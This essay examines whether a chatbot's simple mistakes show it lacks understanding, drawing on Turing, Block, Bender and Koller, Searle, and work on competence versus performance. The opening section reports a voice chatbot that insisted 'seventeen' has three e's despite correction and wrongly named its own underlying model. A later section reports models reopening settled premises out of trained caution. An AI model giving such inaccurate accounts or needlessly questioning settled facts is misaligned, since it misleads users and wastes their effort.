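# What a simple mistake in a long conversation shows about whether a language model understands

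## The argument from simple mistakes, and how a chatbot holds a conversation

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a language model, a neural network that assigns probabilities to what comes next in a text and can use them to generate more. People who talk with a chatbot at length often see it get an elementary fact wrong, lose track of something they told it, or continue as before after they correct it. Many conclude that the model never understood the subject and was only predicting what they meant. Whether that follows depends on what understanding requires and on what else could have caused the mistake.

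In one well-known example, a video maker who goes by Husk posted a clip on 13 September 2026 in which he asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many times the letter e occurs in "seventeen". It answered three. Landymore (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User* that it then spelled the word correctly, with all four e's, and again gave the total as three. Husk objected repeatedly, but it kept giving the same answer. Near the end it replied "Alright", but when Husk asked whether that meant it agreed, it said no and repeated that there were three.

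The voice had also told Husk that it ran on GPT-6, then OpenAI's newest family of models. That was apparently wrong too, because an OpenAI employee replied to the video that ChatGPT Voice was still using an older model, GPT-Live-1. The employee said this model can pass a question to a stronger one but had not done so here. Husk asked why a user's repeated objections would not cause it to pass the question on, and the employee called this a "good point".

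"Older" here means slightly older than GPT-6. OpenAI announced the model on 8 July in *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) and was still launching it for outside developers on 10 September, in *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). According to the July announcement, GPT-Live-1 handles the talking and delegates questions that need web search, deeper reasoning or more complex work. Counting the letters of one word doesn't appear to need any of these, which may be why the model didn't delegate the question. Ten days after the clip, ChatGPT Voice could use all three GPT-6 models, according to Hall's *OpenAI just upgraded ChatGPT Voice in three ways* (2026).

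Husk had put the same question to GPT-Live-1 on the day of its release, and it had answered "two", according to *OpenAI Just Can't Beat This TikToker* (Dellinger, 2026). Two answers are limited evidence, but the change from two to three looks more like a failure to count than a settled false belief about the word, because a person who had learned a wrong spelling would probably give the same wrong number each time.

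The September exchange was short, and the wrong count came in the very first answer. The clip is therefore a good example of a simple error that persists after correction, but it doesn't show a model getting worse as a conversation goes on. People often treat these two problems as one, though they can have different causes.

### How a chatbot produces a reply

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, often a word or part of a word, rather than letter by letter. Software cuts the text into tokens before the model reads it. *GPT-5.2 still counts two r's in strawberry* (Gülen, 2025) gives the example of "strawberry", which reaches the model as "st", "raw" and "berry". This is one reason why counting letters is harder for a model than it looks.

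From the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

P(next token | all the tokens so far)

The program around the network picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. A reply of 300 tokens takes 300 rounds. Because of the randomness, the same model can give different answers to the same question.

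The network gets its probabilities from training. In the main early stage, called next-token prediction, developers run it over an enormous amount of text and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, so that it gives a higher probability to whatever token came next. A model with no other training holds a conversation poorly. In *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, Kelsey Piper (2026) tried one such model on a laptop, an old and weak OpenAI model called GPT-2. She typed "who was the president in 1880", and it continued the sentence with invented details about a president who resigned under fire and later entered Congress. It didn't answer the question because, in ordinary writing, the answer seldom comes right after a fragment like that.

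Chatbots answer because of post-training, which further trains a model to respond as an assistant and solve tasks. Developers train the model to follow instructions, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training strengthens whatever led to the ones that scored well. Piper says this stage favours accuracy, satisfied users and the refusal of some requests. She argues that it is therefore misleading to describe a chatbot as guessing the next word. A reader objected in a comment on the essay that post-training only shifts the probabilities and that the system remains a next-token predictor.

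A chatbot still produces its reply one token at a time, but its probabilities now reflect what earned a good score in training rather than what would come next on a typical web page. Neither fact settles whether such a system can understand anything.

Each message in a conversation, from the user or from the model, is a turn. When the user sends one, the software assembles a transcript of the developer's standing instructions and every turn so far, with markers showing which side each turn came from. The model generates the assistant's next turn from this transcript. *The Death of the Chatbot* (Marusic, 2026) describes the bot as "born" anew each time and handed a record of what came before. Providers can store some of the intermediate computation to avoid repeating it, but the reply still depends only on the weights and the transcript.

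When a user corrects the model, the correction becomes another line in the transcript. It can affect every later reply in that conversation, but it doesn't change the model's weights, so the model has not permanently learned anything. A new conversation starts without the correction, unless the product saves notes about the user and inserts them into later transcripts. The model's own mistakes stay in the transcript too. By the fifth time Husk objected, the transcript held several confident statements that the answer was three, most of them from the model.

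A model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and the conversation so far counts towards that limit. Marusic notes that when a conversation exceeds the limit, some systems have the model summarise the earlier part and work from the summary, which can leave out a detail that the user still regards as common ground.

This turn-by-turn account fits typed chat better than the voice in Husk's clip. ChatGPT's original voice mode worked in turns, with one model transcribing the user's speech, a second writing a reply, and a third reading it aloud. But GPT-Live-1 takes in sound while it is speaking, and OpenAI says it decides many times a second whether to talk, listen, pause, interrupt or use a tool.

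A single product's voice and typed chat can also run on models of quite different strength. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), until July 2026 the voice mode used a GPT-4o-era model, while GPT-5.5 was already available for harder work. Anyone drawing conclusions from a mistake therefore needs to know which model made it. Asking the chatbot is an unreliable way to find out, as Husk's clip shows.

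### The argument in four premises

Written out in full, the reasoning from a simple mistake to a lack of understanding goes like this, where F is some simple fact about the topic:

1. The model got F wrong in a long conversation.
2. Anyone who understood the topic would get F right.
3. So the model does not understand the topic.
4. The best explanation of its earlier good answers is that it was predicting what the user meant.

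Premise 3 follows from premises 1 and 2, so anyone who rejects it must also reject one of them. The weaker of the two is usually premise 2. Taken strictly, it is false of people, because a mathematics teacher who drops a minus sign at the end of a long lesson still understands algebra. It is much more plausible that someone who understood the topic would *rarely* get F wrong. But under this weaker premise, the mistake is only evidence that understanding is missing, not proof, and the strength of that evidence depends on how much more likely the mistake is without understanding than with it.

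The choice of F matters a great deal. Failing to count the e's in "seventeen" would be startling in an adult who could spell the word aloud, but less so in a system that takes in text as tokens. Elementary logic gives the argument a better example, since tokens don't so readily explain mistakes in it. *Generative AI Confidently Wrong* (2026) examines a July 2026 exchange with a paid version of ChatGPT about a disjunctive syllogism, an argument of the form "A or B; not A; therefore B". The author asked several times whether the argument was sound, meaning that its form is valid and its premises are true. ChatGPT went from a qualified yes to no and back to yes, with no new relevant information. It also confused whether the premises were true with whether anyone had independently shown them to be true.

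Husk's voice model kept its position when it should have changed it, while this model changed its position without being given a reason. Both failed to handle a correction, but it is hard to see how one defect could explain both failures. The note concludes that right and wrong reasoning can come with equal confidence, so the reader must already be able to spot the error. This is a point about reliability, and it could be true of a system that understands logic imperfectly or of one that does not understand it at all.

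Few critics write out all four premises, but several come close. The essay *LLMs aren’t world models* describes asking a model for the formula that blends two layers of colour in the painting program Krita. The model replied that the program's "Normal" mode uses no formula and simply shows the upper layer, perhaps affected by its transparency. In fact transparency is where the formula comes in. With an upper layer of opacity α over a solid lower one, the result is a weighted average:

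result = α × upper colour + (1 − α) × lower colour

The essay concludes from this answer that the model does not know how blending works. This is the step from premises 1 and 2 to premise 3. The essay then considers the objection that a different prompt would get a correct explanation, and responds that this would only show that the model knows which words to put after the question.

That reply makes much the same point as premise 4, and it weakens the mistake as evidence. If a right answer can never be evidence of understanding, then the wrong answer about Krita added little to the argument, because the author would have reached the same verdict on a model that explained blending perfectly. The mistake can be evidence against understanding only if a good run of answers could be evidence for it.

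The suspicion behind premise 4 sometimes looks reasonable. On 28 April 2026 the ChatGPT app's official account announced that it could finally count the r's in "strawberry", which chatbots had been getting wrong for years. Users then tried "cranberry", which also has three. One user got the answer "one", and TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple how many rs* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.5 answered "two". A correct answer that disappears when the word changes looks more like a remembered response than like counting. But a remembered response is different from a prediction of what the user meant, which is the explanation premise 4 needs evidence for.

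In *What Kinds of Conversations Can You Have With a Parrot?* (2026), Peter Mawhorter of Wellesley College explains why one slip might reveal so much. Mawhorter imagines a parrot that has memorised an investment banker's replies. With luck, it can give sensible advice for a whole conversation. Over many conversations, it is likely to run out of suitable replies, and then "its mechanisms will be exposed" by a plainly wrong answer. The slip is revealing because the parrot was relying on memorised replies all along, even when its advice was sensible.

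We know from the start that the parrot is following a script, but whether a language model does anything more than that is what's in dispute. Mawhorter recognizes this and imagines a parrot with billions of stored replies and a far more complicated way of choosing among them. He says that "maybe" this parrot could have a real conversation about a portfolio. Its choice of reply might depend at least partly on what the words mean, and it might alternate between real communication and mere imitation in the same conversation. On that view, a mistake could show that understanding failed at one point without showing that it was absent everywhere else. He still advises against relying on such a system, because people are bad at telling real communication from imitation.

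Marusic argues specifically from long conversations. He observes that even the most advanced models get less sharp as a conversation goes on, and he takes this as a clue that they have no real memory, no sense of time and no way to check their statements against the world. He therefore doubts that they are conscious, and asks how there could be understanding without consciousness.

The decline over a long conversation supports this argument less than it first seems to. A person with severe amnesia might need a transcript to follow a long conversation and could still understand what was said. Chatbots with web search can check at least some of what they say. The rest of the argument depends on the link between consciousness and understanding, and a model that performed well for a thousand turns would not affect that link.

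In *Premises, Problems, and the Conversational Blind Spot of Language Models*, the writer Erik Larson makes a narrower complaint that many heavy users will recognise. He distinguishes deciding whether to accept a claim from working out what follows once it is settled. If a doctor says that a biopsy confirmed a skin cancer, the conversation moves on to treatment and prognosis, and nobody asks again whether there was a biopsy unless something new casts doubt on it. Larson finds that models keep questioning premises that were already settled. He suspects that reinforcement learning causes this by rewarding caution about unsupported claims.

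Larson offers this as a preliminary conclusion from his own testing, and his biopsy example is an illustration, not a logged conversation, so it is hard to tell how often the problem occurs. He also grants that models often "reason quite well". A model that keeps reopening the diagnosis may know a good deal about skin cancer and still misjudge what the user is asking. That would be a failure to understand the conversation, whereas premise 3 is about understanding the topic. Larson also has a broader doubt, which would apply even to a model that never made a simple mistake. *The Top 5 Misconceptions About AI Right Now* (2026) argues that nobody has a general solution to the grounding problem, the question of how words connect to the things they stand for.

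Most checks that can separate missing understanding from other causes bear on premise 2. They test whether the model had the knowledge but failed to use it, whether it still had the relevant text in its context, and whether its own earlier answers had misled it. Asking for F again in a new conversation, or looking for F inside the model, tests premise 3 more directly. Premise 4 depends on what the model does when the user's view conflicts with the facts.

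## What different accounts of understanding require

Premise 2 of the argument was that anyone who understood the topic would get the simple fact right. How plausible this is depends on what "understood" means. Understanding could be an ability to answer and reason well, a connection between words and the world, a conscious or intrinsic grasp of meaning, or a certain kind of internal organisation. A simple mistake counts strongly against understanding on some of these accounts and hardly at all on others.

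### Understanding as an ability

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to make the interrogator guess wrong. A machine then takes the man's place, and it plays well if the interrogator guesses wrong as often as before.

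Turing pointed out that people already use something like this game on each other in a viva voce, or oral examination, to find out whether a candidate really understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, an examiner questions a witness who has written a sonnet beginning "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the witness says that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the witness says that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the witness answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Someone who had only memorised the poem could give none of these replies, because the examiner keeps changing a detail and the witness has to work out what difference the change makes.

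On the ability account, a system understands a topic if it can reliably answer questions about it, draw inferences, apply it to new cases and correct its mistakes. That doesn't require perfection. One of Turing's own sample answers is wrong. The interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and after about 30 seconds the player gives 105621 instead of 105721. Turing doesn't remark on the error, though he says later that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because its "deadly accuracy" would otherwise give it away.

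Turing also separated errors of functioning from errors of conclusion. An error of functioning is a mechanical or electrical fault that makes a machine behave differently from its design. An error of conclusion is a false statement, and a machine in perfect working order can make one. Any machine that generalises from experience will sometimes do so, because that method is fallible. The wrong count of the e's in "seventeen" was presumably an error of conclusion rather than a hardware fault, but people who understand a subject also draw false conclusions about it.

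Turing also thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to assume that a mind that has a fact also has all its consequences at once. In Husk's clip, the voice model spelled "seventeen" correctly but still said it had three e's, so it had the fact and missed the consequence. But Turing's remark excuses such a mistake less when the missing step is shorter, and counting four e's in a word the model has just spelled aloud is a very short step.

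The best-known objection to the ability account comes from Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, which describes a machine that converses by looking up its replies. A large team of programmers lists every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one side's contributions are all sensible. The list is finite because English has a finite number of words. Each time the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with the whole exchange so far, picks one at random and types its next sentence. The machine always has a sensible reply, yet Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers did all the thinking in advance. He is writing about intelligence, by which he means the possession of thought or reason, but he extends the point to language with the example that a person could memorise enough replies to converse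 in Chinese while understanding only English.

Nobody could build the full machine. Block takes an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences for an hour's conversation:

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations

That is more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to anything. The machine would meet that definition, and he thinks it plainly would not be intelligent.

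If Block is right, understanding can't be defined as ability, but ability can still be good evidence of it. A real system can't store 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, so one that copes with enough new questions must be doing something other than looking up whole replies. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published response to Block, defends the ability account more directly. It argues that Block's machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not because of its inner processes.

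Short conversations are easier to fake than long ones. Block describes a program of about two hundred lines, written by Joseph Weizenbaum, that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. The program was good at fooling people briefly, but it rarely fooled people for long if they set out to explore what it could do. A fluent chat is therefore weak evidence of ability, much weaker than a run of good answers as an examiner varies the questions. ChatGPT failed a small test of this kind when "strawberry" was changed to "cranberry".

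A wrong answer on one occasion leaves open whether the system lacked the competence to answer correctly. Block distinguishes a disposition, what a system will in fact do when it gets a certain input, from a capacity, what it would do with that input if its internal conditions were also suitable. Someone who pretends to be stupid has the capacity to reply intelligently but not the disposition.

### Understanding as a connection to the world

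Critics of language models often set a requirement for understanding that no amount of good conversation could meet. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the standard argument in 2020, in a parable about an octopus. *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots* (Gomes and Shyam, 2024) retells and criticises it. Two people on separate desert islands talk through an underwater cable, and a highly intelligent octopus taps it. The octopus knows nothing of the world above the surface, but by listening it learns to predict each person's replies more and more accurately. Eventually it takes over one side of the conversation. According to Bender and Koller, the octopus never grasps what the words mean, however good its predictions, because it has never encountered the things the words refer to.

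They define meaning as a relation between expressions and the purposes for which people use them:

M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller define meaning as the pairing of expressions with the intents they communicate. Understanding someone is getting from the expression to the right intent. The octopus in their thought experiment has received an enormous number of expressions but none of the intents, and Bender and Koller think a model trained only on text is in the same position.

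*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave this view its slogan. The paper is largely about the risks of ever larger models, including their environmental impact and the biases in their training data. It also describes a language model as a "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means involving chance), a system that stitches together pieces of language according to how likely they are to combine, without reference to meaning. In WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*, Bender explains the phrase as a way to show vividly that these systems don't understand.

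The phrase has since covered several different claims. The essay *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* argues that the critique is refuted on some interpretations and still valid on others, and that the confusion persists because nobody defined the critique clearly. The claim that models can only repeat or shuffle phrases they have seen is testable, and a model that solves a new kind of problem counts against it. Such a solution doesn't count against the claim that nothing ties the model's words to the world.

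Bender's later statements mostly support the reading on which a model's performance is irrelevant to whether it understands. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’* reports a lecture in which she said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance". Taken literally, as a claim about accuracy, this is false of any model that gets a class of questions right far more often than guessing would. She more plausibly means that nothing in the system aims at the truth, so it produces true and false statements in the same way. *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About AI*, which she wrote with Nanna Inie for Tech Policy Press, argues that even flawless execution of a task we associate with intelligence doesn't make a system intelligent. As in the essay about Krita, the conclusion doesn't depend on whether the model's answers are right.

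The main reply to the octopus thought experiment is that text carries a great deal of knowledge about the world. Gomes and Shyam point out that people have spent centuries writing down what they observed and worked out. They argue that knowledge doesn't require direct contact with its objects, because earlier knowledge can be as good evidence for later knowledge as sensory experience. Much of what anyone knows about ancient Rome or the inside of the sun came this way. They say this removes an objection but doesn't establish that current systems understand anything.

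In *The Singleton Fallacy*, Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021) answer the parable by giving the octopus more to read. In the original story, one islander asks how to use some sticks to fend off a bear. Sahlgren and Carlsson agree that an octopus that had learned only from two people's chat would fail. But they think that if it had also tapped a transatlantic internet cable for twenty years, it could say something reasonably creative about sticks and bears, although it still couldn't recognise either one. They also find it odd that, if intent is the test, a scripted program that books restaurant tables would seem to understand language more fully than a model with near-human reading comprehension, because the program can sort a caller's replies into a few intents.

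These replies work better for some topics than for others. Someone who has only read about pain or the taste of coffee seems to be missing something important, whereas the form of a disjunctive syllogism is all there on the page. With spelling, a model does lack contact with its subject, because it reads tokens rather than letters, even though spelling seems ideal for a system that learns from text. The octopus argument fits a text-only model best, and many chatbots now take in images or sound. Sahlgren and Carlsson expected such input to extend what a model's knowledge of structure covers.

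### Understanding as conscious or intrinsic meaning

A stricter requirement is that the words mean something to the system itself. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued that a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale, which answered questions about short stories, did not meet this requirement. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, programs like Schank's could answer no, as a person would. The story doesn't include this detail, but the programs stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers concluded that such a program literally understood the story.

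Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagines himself in a locked room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him how to match symbols by their shapes and which symbols to hand back. He doesn't know that the batches are background information, a story and questions about the story, or that the symbols he hands back are the answers. Eventually the rules become so good, and he becomes so quick at following them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand any Chinese. Since he is doing everything a computer running a program would do, he concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

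The usual answer, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of the room, and that the whole system, including the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, understands Chinese. Searle responds by imagining that he memorises all the rules and symbols, does every calculation in his head and works outdoors. He still wouldn't understand Chinese, and he argues that the system couldn't either, because everything in the system would now be in him.

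That last step is open to doubt. Suppose a man who has never heard of chess memorises a chess program and carries it out in his head, writing down strings of digits that an assistant turns into moves. He couldn't say what a bishop is, but the arrangement might still beat most players. His ignorance doesn't settle what the process he carries out can do. Searle could say that it plays chess only in the way an adding machine adds. The two sides would then still disagree about whether any process could be enough for understanding. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* lists five other standard replies, including one that gives the program a robot body, which would supply the connection to the world that the octopus lacked.

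Searle's argument concerns intentionality, the way a thought is *about* something, which he attributes to the causal powers of brains. Others require consciousness, as Marusic does when he asks how there could be understanding without it. Turing knew a version of this objection from a 1949 lecture by Professor Jefferson, who would not grant that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that, on the most extreme form of this view, the only way to be sure that another person thinks is to be that person. In practice, he said, we adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

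In *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, Masley (2026) uses Block's distinction between two kinds of consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is the felt experience of being someone. Access consciousness is the availability of information to many parts of a mind at once, which an outside observer could describe completely. Masley argues that thinking and understanding mostly depend on neither, and that where they do depend on consciousness, they depend on access consciousness, which current models can reproduce. Masley does not claim that models feel anything.

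This is a good answer to someone who treats consciousness as indivisible, but it is less likely to persuade Searle. Access consciousness is a matter of how information flows, and Searle would say that he could follow rules for moving information around the room and still not know what any of it meant. The two positions differ on whether a complete description of the processing could leave out understanding.

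An error has almost no bearing on that dispute. Searle stipulates that the answers he gives from inside the room are as good as a native speaker's, and he still concludes that he doesn't understand Chinese. If he misread a rule and handed out the wrong symbol, he wouldn't understand Chinese any less than before.

### Understanding as inner organisation

Block took his conversation machine to show that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism. One of his examples is a man named Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, as Black against the first and White against the second. Jones plays the first grandmaster's moves against the second and the second's replies against the first. His games are brilliant, but we can learn nothing from them about how well he understands chess.

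On this account, a system understands a topic when it contains structures that track how the topic works and uses them to produce its answers. For example, a system could add any two five-digit numbers by storing every sum. There are 90,000 five-digit numbers, so the table would need 90,000 × 90,000, or 8.1 billion, entries. The system could instead store the 100 sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying. Both methods give the same answers on five-digit numbers, but only the second also works on six-digit numbers, because it reflects how addition works.

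On this account, the pattern of a system's mistakes can sometimes be evidence that the right structure is there. Turing's wrong sum, 105621, is an example. In the tens column, 5 plus 6 plus the carried 1 makes 12, so another 1 should be carried to the hundreds column. Forgetting that 1 gives exactly 105621. The error looks like a single slip by someone who knows how to carry, whereas a faulty entry in a table of sums could as easily have been wrong in any other way. Answers that are wrong in a different way each time, as Husk's "two" and then "three" were, don't provide this evidence.

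Psychologism doesn't require a mind to work like ours. It only requires that at least one kind of processing, such as looking up recorded replies, doesn't count as intelligent, and many other kinds might count. Block answers the objection that it favours human-like minds by imagining Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose psychological mechanisms turn out to be very different from ours. He says it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason.

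It is harder to say which kinds do count. Block thinks that his machine lacks "richness", which may have something to do with general principles of learning and problem solving, but he admits that he can't say much more. He considers requiring an intelligent system to avoid any search that grows exponentially with the length of the task, which would exclude his machine. But this already puts a condition on the inner processing, and Block doubts that it is enough. A computer might predict someone's replies without an exponential search, by calculating the path of every particle in their body, and he would still deny that it was thinking.

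How a language model was trained doesn't settle whether it understands. Gomes and Shyam argue that next-token prediction is a way for a model to acquire language and implies nothing about how the model then uses that language. A model might learn to predict the answers to sums by storing many of them, by developing something like a carrying rule, or by a mixture of the two. To find out which, researchers would have to test the model on unfamiliar sums or examine its internal workings.

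### One word for many things

All four accounts use the verb "understand," which people learned by applying it to each other. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London who also works at DeepMind, calls it a serious mistake to apply the intuitions we use with other people to AI systems without reflection. VentureBeat's *Why we must be careful about how we speak* reports his warning and notes that words like "knows" and "believes" are harmless for most devices but need more care with a system that imitates human conversation so well.

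Premise 2 rests on an intuition of this kind, that abilities which go together in people, such as spelling a word aloud and counting its letters, also go together in a language model. Shanahan's caution applies equally to a good answer, since a person who can explain photosynthesis fluently usually has other abilities that a model giving the same explanation may not have.

People disagree about whether to use words like "understand" for language models. Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, recommend replacing such words with descriptions of what people build and use a system to do, even if the result is longer or clunkier. Masley thinks that avoiding human words can also mislead, when it implies that a system lacks abilities it has. Nobody objects to saying that a forklift "lifted" a crate, although once only people and animals lifted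 things. When a model makes a simple mistake, writers can usually avoid this disagreement by naming the ability in question. For example, "it can't reliably count letters" is easier to check than "it doesn't understand words".

Sahlgren and Carlsson would approve of the narrower statement. The singleton fallacy of their title is the assumption that understanding is one uniform thing that a system either has or lacks. They use the word "door" to distinguish several kinds. Using the word correctly in sentences takes structural understanding, and pointing to a door takes referential understanding. If someone carrying a heavy load approaches and calls out "door!", recognizing the request for help takes social understanding. A person who answers "yes, it is" has missed the request despite knowing what a door is. They add a possible performative kind, the ability to carry out an instruction such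 as "perform a backflip and land in a split", which most people can understand but couldn't do.

Despite these distinctions, Bender and Searle can still each answer that they mean one particular kind of understanding and that models lack it. But the distinctions make it harder to infer the absence of one kind from the absence of another. The model in Larson's example that keeps reopening a settled diagnosis resembles the person who answers "yes, it is".

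Understanding also varies by topic. A model that can't count the e's in "seventeen" may still be able to identify seventeen as prime, and may be able to prove it. The wrong answer about Krita was evidence about the model's understanding of colour blending, and perhaps of painting software, but hardly of contract law. People's understanding is uneven too, in ways that are more familiar. Concluding that a model doesn't understand anything would require failures across many unrelated topics, or an argument like Searle's that doesn't depend on failures.

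Understanding of a single topic comes in degrees. Sahlgren and Carlsson treat proficiency in a language as a continuous scale from incompetence to mastery, and they note that no single person has every linguistic skill. Searle also accepts degrees, saying that he understands English fully, French less well, German even less and Chinese not at all. But he thinks a computer has "zero" understanding rather than partial understanding. Someone who agrees with him can't treat a mistake as a sign of *less* understanding, because on his view the model had none to begin with. On the other accounts, partial understanding is often the most likely explanation for a mistake. A student who solves most quadratic equations but fails whenever the roots are negative understands part of the method, and it is useful to find out which part.

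| Account | What it requires | What a simple mistake shows |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Answering, inferring, applying and correcting reliably | Some evidence against understanding, and more if the error recurs when the question changes |
| Connection to the world or to intent | Words tied to things or to speakers' purposes | Almost nothing, because an error-free model could lack the connection too |
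| Conscious or intrinsic meaning | Words that mean something to the system itself | Almost nothing, because perfect answers would not supply the meaning |
| Inner organisation | Structures that track the topic and produce the answers | Some evidence, for or against, depending on the pattern of errors |

Someone who holds one of the middle two accounts can still be right that the model doesn't understand, but they would need to argue for that with the octopus or Chinese room thought experiment. The model's mistake would add very little support. People can easily switch accounts without noticing if they treat the mistake as proof that the model lacks an ability, then say that understanding doesn't depend on ability when the model gets the next ten questions right.

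The mistake carries some weight under both the ability and inner-organisation accounts, but the two can lead to different conclusions about the same model. The model might pass a long examination using shortcuts that happen to work on every question, or it might contain a sound method for solving a problem but fail to use it when the problem comes up late in a conversation. Repeated questioning is the natural test of ability, while a claim about inner organisation may also need evidence from inside the model.

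## Missing knowledge or failure to use it

A native English speaker may say "I swimmed yesterday" and still know that the past tense of "swim" is "swam". Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, uses this slip to explain the distinction between competence and performance that the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in 1965. Competence is the knowledge or ability a system has, whether or not it shows on a given occasion, and performance is what the system does on that occasion. If the two can differ in a language model as they do in people, premise 2 is too strong, because a model could understand a topic and still get a simple fact about it wrong.

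People often fail to use what they know because their memory is limited. Most listeners, for example, lose track of "the dog who bit the cat that Jay's son Ross fed barked". They know how such phrases work but can't hold so many unfinished ones in memory. By contrast, an English speaker who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks knowledge of the language.

Good performance can mislead too. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, contrast a student who passes a test by cheating with one who knows the material but fails because of nerves. They argue that researchers readily suspect a language model is like the first student but seldom consider that it might be like the second. To avoid assuming that a model has knowledge in the human sense, they define competence as the capacity to meet a standard on a task under ideal conditions.

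Psychologists have ways to tell missing competence from poor performance. Babies may drop their favourite toys because they don't know that unsupported objects fall, or just because they have poor control of their hands. Researchers therefore showed them puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated in mid-air, and the babies stared longer at the floating ones, as if surprised. Firestone compares this with the case of Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee. Chimpanzees may be unable to speak English simply because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised Nim among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. In both cases the researchers removed an obstacle to performance. The babies then showed what they knew, while Nim's continued failure made it more likely that he lacked the competence.

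Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds of obstacle for language models. A test may require a skill other than the one it is meant to measure, the model may have too little computation to reach the answer, or another process inside the model may interfere.

### Asking a model and measuring its probabilities

Tests of grammar give a clear example of an extra demand. Suppose that researchers want to know whether a model has learned that a plural subject takes a plural verb. They can give it the words "The keys to the cabinet" and check whether

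P("are" | "The keys to the cabinet") > P("is" | "The keys to the cabinet")

Researchers can also ask a model which word is most likely to come next in a sentence. To answer correctly, the model must have learned the grammar and be able to report on it. A model that has learned the grammar may still fail, just as a fluent speaker may be unable to explain a rule they always follow.

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared prompting a model with directly measuring the probabilities it assigns to words. They tested six models, three from the Flan-T5 family and three of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. The models had to predict the last word of a sentence, choose the more plausible of two endings (an archer releases an arrow or an interview), judge whether a single sentence was good English, and pick the better of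 two sentences. The probabilities nearly always gave results at least as good as the models' answers. The two measures agreed less as the question moved further from predicting the next word. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to a question about language isn't conclusive evidence that the model has failed to learn the rule.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The study left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI did not provide their token probabilities, and it gave the models no worked examples. Later chatbots have had far more training in answering questions, so the gap may be smaller for them.

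Comparing the probabilities of sentences also tests knowledge better in some subjects than in others. Knowing a rule of grammar may be little more than assigning higher probabilities to correct sentences than to incorrect ones. But a model might assign a higher probability to a true medical sentence than to a false one only because the true one resembles more of the training text.

Newer work has found the same gap in a different ability. In a false-belief test, someone hears that Maxi put his chocolate in one cupboard and that it was moved while he was away, and must say where Maxi will look. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Kouwenhoven and colleagues to show that a model without post-training may be unable to answer in the required format, yet still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it gives to alternative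 endings.

### Whether more time helps

A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, which may not be enough for a problem with several steps if it has to answer immediately. Writing out the steps first gives it more computation, because the network runs again for each new token and can use the tokens it has already written.

Millière and Rathkopf give an example in which the model doesn't write out any reasoning. Huginn-0125 is an experimental model that can repeat part of its internal processing before it produces a word. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who was making lamps from jars and glow sticks and needed bigger jars, because "the ____ were too big". After only a few repetitions the model favoured "jars", which makes no sense, but after more it favoured "glow sticks". The weights and the sentence were the same both times, so the first answer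 didn't show that the model couldn't solve the problem.

This example conflicts with an objection that the linguist Roni Katzir raised in 2023. People who misread a tangled sentence often get it right when given more time. Katzir argued that "further time and resources are of no use" to a language model, so a wrong answer directly reveals a lack of competence. Hu and Levy take the reasoning to be that the weights and the preceding text fix the model's probabilities, and that the model always computes them in full, without interference from anything like tiredness or distraction.

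But giving the same response every time doesn't show that a model lacks the competence. A calculator with a broken middle bar in its display shows every 8 as a 0, even though its circuits have done the sum correctly. Hu and Levy suggest a similar division for language models, in which the probabilities a model gives to sentences reflect its competence and its replies to questions reflect its performance.

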